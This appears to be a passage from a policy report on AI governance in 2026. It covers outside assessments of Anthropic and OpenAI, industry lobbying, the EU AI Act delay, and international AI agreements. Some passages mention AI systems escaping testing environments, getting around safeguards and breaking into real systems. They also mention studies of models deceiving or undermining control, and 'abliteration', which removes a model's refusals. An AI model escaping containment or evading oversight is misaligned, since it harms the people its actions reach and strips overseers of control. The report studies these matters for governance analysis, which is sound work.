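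METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

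Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

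Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods that sped it up could make rivals faster too. But the cuts also protect a commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the removed material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. A legislator who reads the assessment gets METR's judgement but cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

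Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have influenced this conclusion, though the company might have reached it alone.

OpenAI promised similar openness and has so far delivered less. On 12 September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Ten days later the company set out seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish their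 own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The delay has a good precedent in software security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, so that criminals do not learn of it first. The case for delay is weaker when researchers find that a company's tests are poor, because attackers cannot exploit that directly and the public may want to know at once.

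The projects are also limited. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people there for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

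Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". It used this right within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

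All of these arrangements depend on a company's invitation. If the company withholds documents, METR and Apollo can only decline to take part or complain in public, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand the documents and fine the company for withholding them.

### Threats to withhold products or investment

A company can warn a government that the country will lose a product or a data centre if a rule takes effect. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The EU kept binding duties for general-purpose models in the final law.

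In 2023 the Canadian parliament passed a law to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Meta carried out its threat to block news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. News brought Meta little revenue, so it lost little by blocking it. An AI developer would find it harder to leave a country whose hospitals and banks pay it well, so a threat to leave would be more credible in Kenya, where customers pay American developers far less than in Canada.

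Governments may also worry about harming their own AI companies. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models on which other AI products are built, after the French developer Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied for lighter regulation. They argued that strict rules would hold back European competitors to American companies. The compromise kept binding rules but applied the strictest ones only to the largest models. Three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had presented Mistral as a route to European independence.

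In the United States, companies make the same kind of argument by pointing to the race with China. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that delaying a release "even by a month" could end the country's lead, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. Most such warnings are hard to test, because companies make them in private and a government that gives way has no reason to say so. A warning can also be true, and if a rule would make a data centre unprofitable, officials need to hear that before they pass it.

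### How a voluntary promise becomes a rule

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy describing which dangerous abilities they would test their models for and what they would do if they found them. Other developers followed. The EU and California later wrote rules requiring frontier model developers to produce similar policies.

The companies' safety frameworks gave lawmakers a workable template, since nobody outside the companies had experience of managing these risks. But the companies had also settled the form of the frameworks, and each one still chooses much of what its own framework says. California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to run a named test before every release than a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

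### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to EU technology law, postponed part of the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Similar rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later.

In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. In July the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

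The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the National Law Review, it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| Rules | What companies asked for in July 2025 | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Two-year delay | 16-month delay |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Two-year delay | 12-month delay |
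| General-purpose models | Two-year delay | No delay |
| Apps that make fake nude images | No request | New ban from 2 December 2026 |

The reversal between July and November gave the companies much of what they wanted and looks like a success for lobbying, but the Commission also had a practical problem. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the technical standards for high-risk systems in 2025 and were running late. Without those standards, a company selling hiring software would have had to prove that it met general legal requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, with no agreed way to measure accuracy. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Several member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

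European politicians had also become worried about the economy. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in an influential 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology companies, and a year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Sweden's prime minister had already asked for a pause. Meanwhile, the US government was pressing the EU over its digital laws.

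The late standards probably explain some of the delay, because they made the original date hard to defend. The Commission first proposed to start the rules once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start, as one would expect if standards were the main concern. The final law instead fixed those later dates. Industry was also involved in writing the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing them worked for companies or consultancies.

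The best evidence of the limits of lobbying is that the rules for general-purpose models were not delayed, although the richest companies had the most to gain from a delay. The delay to the rules for high-risk AI mainly helped firms that build or use AI products, many of them European. It also means that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection.

### The White House Accord

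On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, are not among the six.

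The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but it cannot judge whether the company's controls are good enough until the standards are set. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, it can also avoid firms known to be strict. Banks and other listed companies choose their financial auditors too, but professional regulators oversee those auditors and investors can sue them.

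Because the commitments are voluntary, missing a deadline is not in itself an offence, and the government would have to use other powers against the company. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices, and agencies can take their contracts elsewhere. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. The promises Anthropic made to get the June export order ended also show that companies can find it hard to refuse a legally voluntary commitment.

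A loose commitment lets a company decide what counts as keeping it. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this may be true, but that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also credits the company for choosing four credible assessors without being forced to. A government-backed promise can thus make a weaker programme look sufficient, although without the Accord, Meta and SpaceX might have had no deadline.

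### What five companies ask for

Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five developers. All five accept some role for government but disagree about whether it should be able to stop a model.

| Company | Government power over models | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New agency that can test models and block a release that risks catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Keep them unless a federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal |
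| OpenAI | Build up the existing federal testing centre; silent on blocking releases | Independent audits | Use them as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Yearly audits by established firms | No explicit position on overriding them |
| Microsoft (2023) | New regulator that licenses models and data centres | Testing as part of licensing | Critical of the current patchwork |
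| Meta | No review before release; shares partly trained models with the government | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Each company's position suits its business to some extent. Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own stated process, which favours companies with large compliance departments. Microsoft's plan is three years old and predates much of the current competition. Meta has had fewer restrictions than its rivals on how it releases models and argues for keeping it that way. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so a strict law would harm its public image less than Meta's.

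But self-interest does not predict every detail of what companies propose. Anthropic proposes that developers report stolen model weights within 15 days. That deadline is later than the one in the EU's Code of Practice, but the proposal would add a duty that the company does not have under SB 53.

Companies also disagree about open weights. Google joined a July 2026 statement endorsing open-weight models, while Microsoft acknowledges an unresolved tension between openness and security. In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request does not directly contradict the endorsement of open weights, but the two are hard to combine because a government that can tell a developer to wait before using a powerful model in research cannot give that order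 to everyone who has downloaded one.

A company's view of openness often follows from how it earns money. A cloud company can charge for running open-weight models, and a chip company sells more chips if more organisations run their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to models that customers cannot copy. Security arguments for keeping weights secret may be correct, as the difficulty of recalling Kimi K3 suggests, but these two companies would also gain if governments accepted them.

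The sharpest dispute is over the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Amodei called for frontier developers to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In November Amodei proposed a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture".

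### Testing the capture charge

Regulatory capture means a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve an industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. James Lewis, a former US diplomat, makes the same point about AI: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*).

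The charge is strongest when a rule has a high fixed cost. Suppose assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.05 percent of the $40 billion Anthropic now spends on compute each year, but a fifth of the budget of a new company with $100 million. Investors might then decide not to back the new company. A power to block training would add another risk for newcomers, because they lack an established developer's lawyers and contacts in the agency.

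A revenue threshold like SB 53's, or one based on compute, can remove most of this effect. If Amodei's rules applied only to companies near the frontier, the new company would not face them until it had nearly caught up. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture therefore depends partly on where the eventual bill sets the threshold.

The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage. It would apply to Anthropic while the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's recent lag behind the best closed models, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead over Chinese developers if they did not wait too. But a wait that applied to every American laboratory would make it harder for the others to overtake the leader.

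Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily agree between themselves to slow down, because an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Companies that sincerely want a slower pace therefore have a reason to ask the government for a law. Such a law would impose limits that the companies may not be allowed to agree on themselves, so Congress has good reason to examine who would benefit.

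Supporters of industry involvement reply that regulators need expertise. An official who has never trained a frontier model may set a test that developers can pass without making anything safer. This is a strong argument for consulting companies and for putting outside evaluators in their laboratories, but it does not justify letting a company decide which of the evaluators' findings the public can read. Governments can also build their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with its own staff and can disagree with a developer about the results.

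Some companies have asked for binding rules, which is another reply to the claim that the industry is trying to escape regulation. General requests are weak evidence, because companies risk nothing by making them until a bill is close to passing. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, and said that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic was lukewarm about it at first, but obtained amendments and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature voted. Supporting a specific bill that would bind the company is better evidence that it wants regulation, though SB 53 mostly requires things that Anthropic already did.

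Researchers have mostly studied regulatory capture in AI by asking people about it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned managing information. These are informed opinions about how influence works and don't measure how far it changed any law. *AI regulation* similarly treats capture as something companies sometimes attempt.

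On this evidence, "capture" is too strong a word for American policy as a whole. AI companies want different policies, voters rejected some of the candidates the companies funded, and Congress has neither overridden state laws nor passed Amodei's plan. The word fits better where the public cannot see what companies know. A legislator can discount a lobbyist's argument or return a donation, but cannot replace evidence that a company has removed from a report.

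### People who cannot vote in the producer state

Americans who dislike the industry's influence can vote against politicians who accept its money, as many did in November, but Kenyans who use the same models cannot. US law also bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from donating to American election campaigns. The Kenyan government can hire lobbyists in Washington, but it would have to compete with companies that spend millions of dollars each quarter. Those companies can also lobby in Brussels and Nairobi.

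The rules that Washington makes, or fails to make, also affect people abroad. If Congress gave an agency the power to block dangerous models, a hospital in Nairobi would be safer, and if companies persuaded Congress not to, the hospital would stay exposed. It would have no say in either case. Such an agency could also decide that a model was too dangerous for foreigners but leave it on sale to Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the country producing a model grants access as a privilege and can withdraw it, even from allies.

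Companies represent foreign users indirectly, to some extent, because they want to keep them as customers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to press for an end to the June export order, and customers in allied countries benefited when it succeeded. But a company speaks for people abroad only as far as their interests match its own. Anthropic has reason to consider a Frankfurt bank that pays for Fable when it decides what to ask of Washington. It has less commercial reason to consider a patient in Kenya who gets a wrong answer from someone else's app, or a hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model, because neither is a customer.

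## What governments have agreed so far

A Kenyan patient can't vote in US elections, but Kenya's government can negotiate with other governments, and it has joined several international agreements on AI since 2023. None of them gives a Kenyan regulator the right to see how the Californian company in the earlier example tested its model.

The table groups the main agreements and proposals by what their members are expected to do. A text with no legal force is a political promise that no court can order a state or company to keep.

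| Agreement | Members | United States and China | Legal force | Duties on developers | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protecting rights** | | | | | |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed | US has signed; China has not | Binding on those that ratify, once enough have | None directly | States report to each other |
| **Stating shared aims** | | | | | |
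| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Both | None | None | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | US only | None | None | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | 62 countries | China only | None | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 88 countries and organisations | Both | None | None | None |
| Call for Control (2026) | About 30 countries | Neither at launch | None | Asks for testing before release | None |
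| **Promises by developers** | | | | | |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | G7 countries; companies volunteer | US only | None | Eleven points on managing risk | Companies' own reports |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Companies from both | None | Publish a safety framework with risk limits | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | 9 countries and 9 companies | Neither government | None | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down | Published test results |
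| **Testing and sharing knowledge** | | | | | |
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | 9 countries and the EU | US only | None | None | Joint tests |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | All UN members | China supports them; US opposed the panel | Not binding | None | None |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | 2 countries | Both | None | None | Planned channel for incidents |
| **Still a proposal** | | | | | |
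| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Both are in the G20 | Undecided | Disclosure and independent checks | Undecided |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The first signatories in September 2024 included Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU, according to Irish Tech News. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

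The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories that have not ratified. The United States signed under President Biden and has not ratified either.

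A state that joins must make sure that AI used by its public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess the risks, keep records and give people a way to complain. If Kenya joined and its public hospitals adopted the medical app, the government would have to give patients a way to challenge decisions that seriously affected their rights.

The treaty exempts much of what makes frontier models a problem for other countries. It does not cover national defence, and a state can also exclude activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international human rights law.

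Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception for such testing could matter if a model escapes during a test. If it broke into a hospital's records, for instance, the developer's government could not easily call the test a purely internal matter.

The treaty's rule on private companies is its loosest. A state has to address the risks that companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". American negotiators pressed for this flexibility. Even if the United States ratified the treaty, it could therefore decide that its existing laws and company promises were enough for the Californian developer.

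The treaty has no inspectors or court of its own. Each member reports on its progress within two years of joining and periodically after that, and members settle disputes by negotiation. For EU countries, the AI Act already covers most of the treaty's requirements. The treaty could add more in countries such as Georgia or Moldova, which have fewer rules of their own.

### Four summits and a code of conduct

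Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as Infosecurity Magazine's *28 Countries Sign Bletchley Declaration on Responsible Development of AI* reports. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together to understand it. China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said at the summit that AI should always remain "under human control", according to Courthouse News.

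The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Kenya and the United States signed, but China did not. The ministers also planned to propose shared risk thresholds before the next summit. A threshold might be the amount of help with a biological weapon that makes a model too dangerous to release.

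Governments arrived at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 without shared thresholds. The agenda had widened to include jobs, energy use and access to AI. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, counts 62 signatories to the final statement, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. GIGA calls the summit a turning point because earlier summits had focused on collaboration, while in Paris the major powers showed that they were willing to compete.

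In New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and relies on voluntary cooperation. Of the four summits, only Bletchley and New Delhi produced a statement that both the United States and China signed, and neither statement specified a level of risk at which a developer should stop.

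In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued a voluntary code of conduct directly to AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process. The code's 11 points include testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting on their abilities and limits. In February 2025 the OECD started a reporting framework in which companies answer standard questions about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations filed the first reports that year.

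These reports could help a regulator in a country such as Kenya or Norway compare developers without having to persuade each one to reply. But the OECD does not check the answers, and developers can choose not to take part.

### Joint testing by national institutes

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their publicly funded AI safety institutes to make their technical work compatible, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The plan included monitoring incidents and sharing information about models' abilities and risks, according to India Education Diary's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

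The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its mission statement, published in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes a forum for technical experts and gives the network no power over developers.

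In the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined one of Meta's Llama models to find out whether different institutes would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score. This matters if countries are to accept each other's tests, since a British regulator cannot rely on a Japanese result if British testers would have given the same model a different score.

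The second test, led by Singapore, covered two models in ten languages, including Swahili. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili. This makes the test more useful to the patient in the Kenyan case than most of the summit declarations. The institutes also found that an AI system used to grade the answers made enough mistakes to need human checks. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

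The models in the first two tests had published weights, so the institutes could run them without the developers' permission. To test a closed model before its release, they need the company's cooperation. The network also gives its members no right of access to a model. Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards, but the June export order cut off Britain along with everyone else.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes a narrower job, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if they disagree about whether to restrict the model.

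Pairs of countries sometimes move faster than the network. The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. Britain and Norway are only starting to work together. On 12 November 2026 they agreed to explore closer cooperation between their AI bodies, which could include sharing testing practices and knowledge of advanced systems. The agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

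In November 2023, 22 security agencies from 18 countries, not including China, jointly recommended ways to make AI systems "secure by design". They advised developers to monitor systems for abuse, protect data and vet software suppliers, according to cw.no's *US, UK, Japan, and other major powers sign AI security accord*.

The United States has also led Pax Silica, an agreement launched in 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. The agreement may help members obtain hardware, but it does not cover the safety of the models that run on that hardware.

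### The UN bodies and China's proposals

The UN is the only forum where nearly every dependent state has a seat. Its education and science agency, UNESCO, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on the risks, opportunities and effects of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. Governments and other groups then discuss the findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which a General Assembly resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

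In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American scientists can still serve on the panel, but it cannot require anyone to provide evidence. It therefore has to rely on published research and whatever companies, most of them American, choose to share.

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can make decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Council has discussed AI several times since July 2023, including at a meeting on 23 September 2026. The Paris Call, backed by governments and companies, later listed that meeting among the efforts it built on but cited no decision from it.

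China supports a central role for the UN. Writing in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a journal published with support from Shanghai's government, Li (2026) calls the UN the most universal, representative and authoritative platform for AI governance. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in 2023, gives development and security equal importance and stresses respect for each country's sovereignty. This appeals to governments that resent American control over chips and models.

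In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries get access to AI.

For Kenya, such a body might bring cheaper models, training and a say in decisions. But members could come to rely on China much as other countries rely on the United States. Beijing could still restrict the release of Chinese models, and it could cite respect for sovereignty to refuse outside inspection of its laboratories.

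Li concedes that existing institutions move slowly, by gradual steps and consensus, while AI advances quickly. Li recommends starting with small groups that agree on limited goals, then bringing the results to larger bodies. Several Western governments tried something similar in autumn 2026.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page appeal with three requests, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They were reacting to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems.

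- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
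- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries joined at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, as well as the president of the European Commission. The number of countries grew to about 30 by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the day after the launch.

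In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin said the appeal had no real power. The wording supports this criticism, because the leaders ask companies to adopt mandatory testing but do not promise to pass the law that would make it mandatory. Most could pass such a law for models sold in their own countries. Outside the EU, though, the dependent states that Schwab and colleagues surveyed had almost no binding testing rules.

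The appeal does commit its signatories politically to an idea that several had not publicly backed before. If Kenya's parliament debates the 2026 bill that would require developers to test their models, the bill's supporters can point out that President William Ruto has already asked for this. A duty to test does little for Kenya if only American and British experts can understand the results. The appeal's request for fair access to evaluation addresses this problem, which most declarations leave vague.

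### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting declaration, known as the Paris Call, covers developers' duties more fully than any earlier government declaration. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

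*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond rules that apply only once a model reaches the market, and it responds directly to the summer's escapes from testing environments.

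The shutdown promise covers only operations the developer controls, so it does not apply to published weights that other people are running. For those weights, the developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights to stop it refusing requests. They say it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but they do not promise any action.

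The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. OpenAI could therefore keep the limits that Apollo Research has complained about and still claim to comply.

Developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The declaration does not specify which country's authorities count when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. If only the standards of the developer's home country count, the promise adds little for Canada or Norway. For the American signatories, the promise would then depend largely on what the US government requires, including the minimum standards due in January under the voluntary White House Accord.

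Governments, too, promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and share warnings about serious incidents. They also recognise that laws should specify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. The patient in Kenya would benefit if that led to a right to sue the Californian developer. But one injury is probably too small to count as large-scale damage, and neither Kenya nor the United States has signed.

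CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Ministers in Seoul had promised to set such limits two and a half years earlier. A company can disclose that its model helps with hacking, publish the test results and still release the model without breaching the declaration.

The declaration's supporters can reply that governments need comparable measurements before they can agree on a limit. The signatories plan a common format for publishing non-sensitive evaluation results and a public repository to hold them. That would let a ministry without its own testers look up a model before buying it. The declaration sets no deadline for the repository and names nobody to run it.

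### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

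The G20 has an advantage over the Norwegian and French initiatives because both the United States and China are members. But G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so either country could weaken or block them. Britain could also gather a smaller group of willing countries, which would be easier but might leave out the two governments that matter most.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. If the talks take a long time, waiting for them could delay rules that Britain can make alone. A British law already in force might strengthen Burnham's position, because other governments would have a working example to copy.

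### American and Chinese talks

The two producer states have also talked directly. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its account of the meeting. The promise was narrow, and neither country was likely to hand that decision to a machine, but it showed that they could agree about AI.

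After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese power company, for example, US officials could use the channel to quickly tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. Beijing might not believe them, however, because the channel includes no agreed way to verify what either side reports.

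The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments gave different accounts of the meeting. President Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, they should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

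A spoken promise can still guide officials who know their president made it. But holding a government to a spoken promise is much harder than holding it to a written one, because the two sides may disagree about what they promised. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that one turns the system on. A written text would at least show whether the two governments were using the same definition.

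The dialogue also leaves out all other countries. If Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict the most dangerous models, Kenya would be safer from attacks using them, but the two governments could just as easily agree to keep the best models for themselves.

### What has changed in practice

The 2024 Seoul summit has had the clearest effect on developers, as companies made promises there alongside governments. Sixteen developers, and later 20, agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, which was due before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each would set risk thresholds and, as a last resort, would not develop or release a model that it could not keep below them.

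Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul meeting. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish. By METR's count, twelve companies had such policies by the end of 2025. EU and Californian rules now give developers a further reason to keep them.

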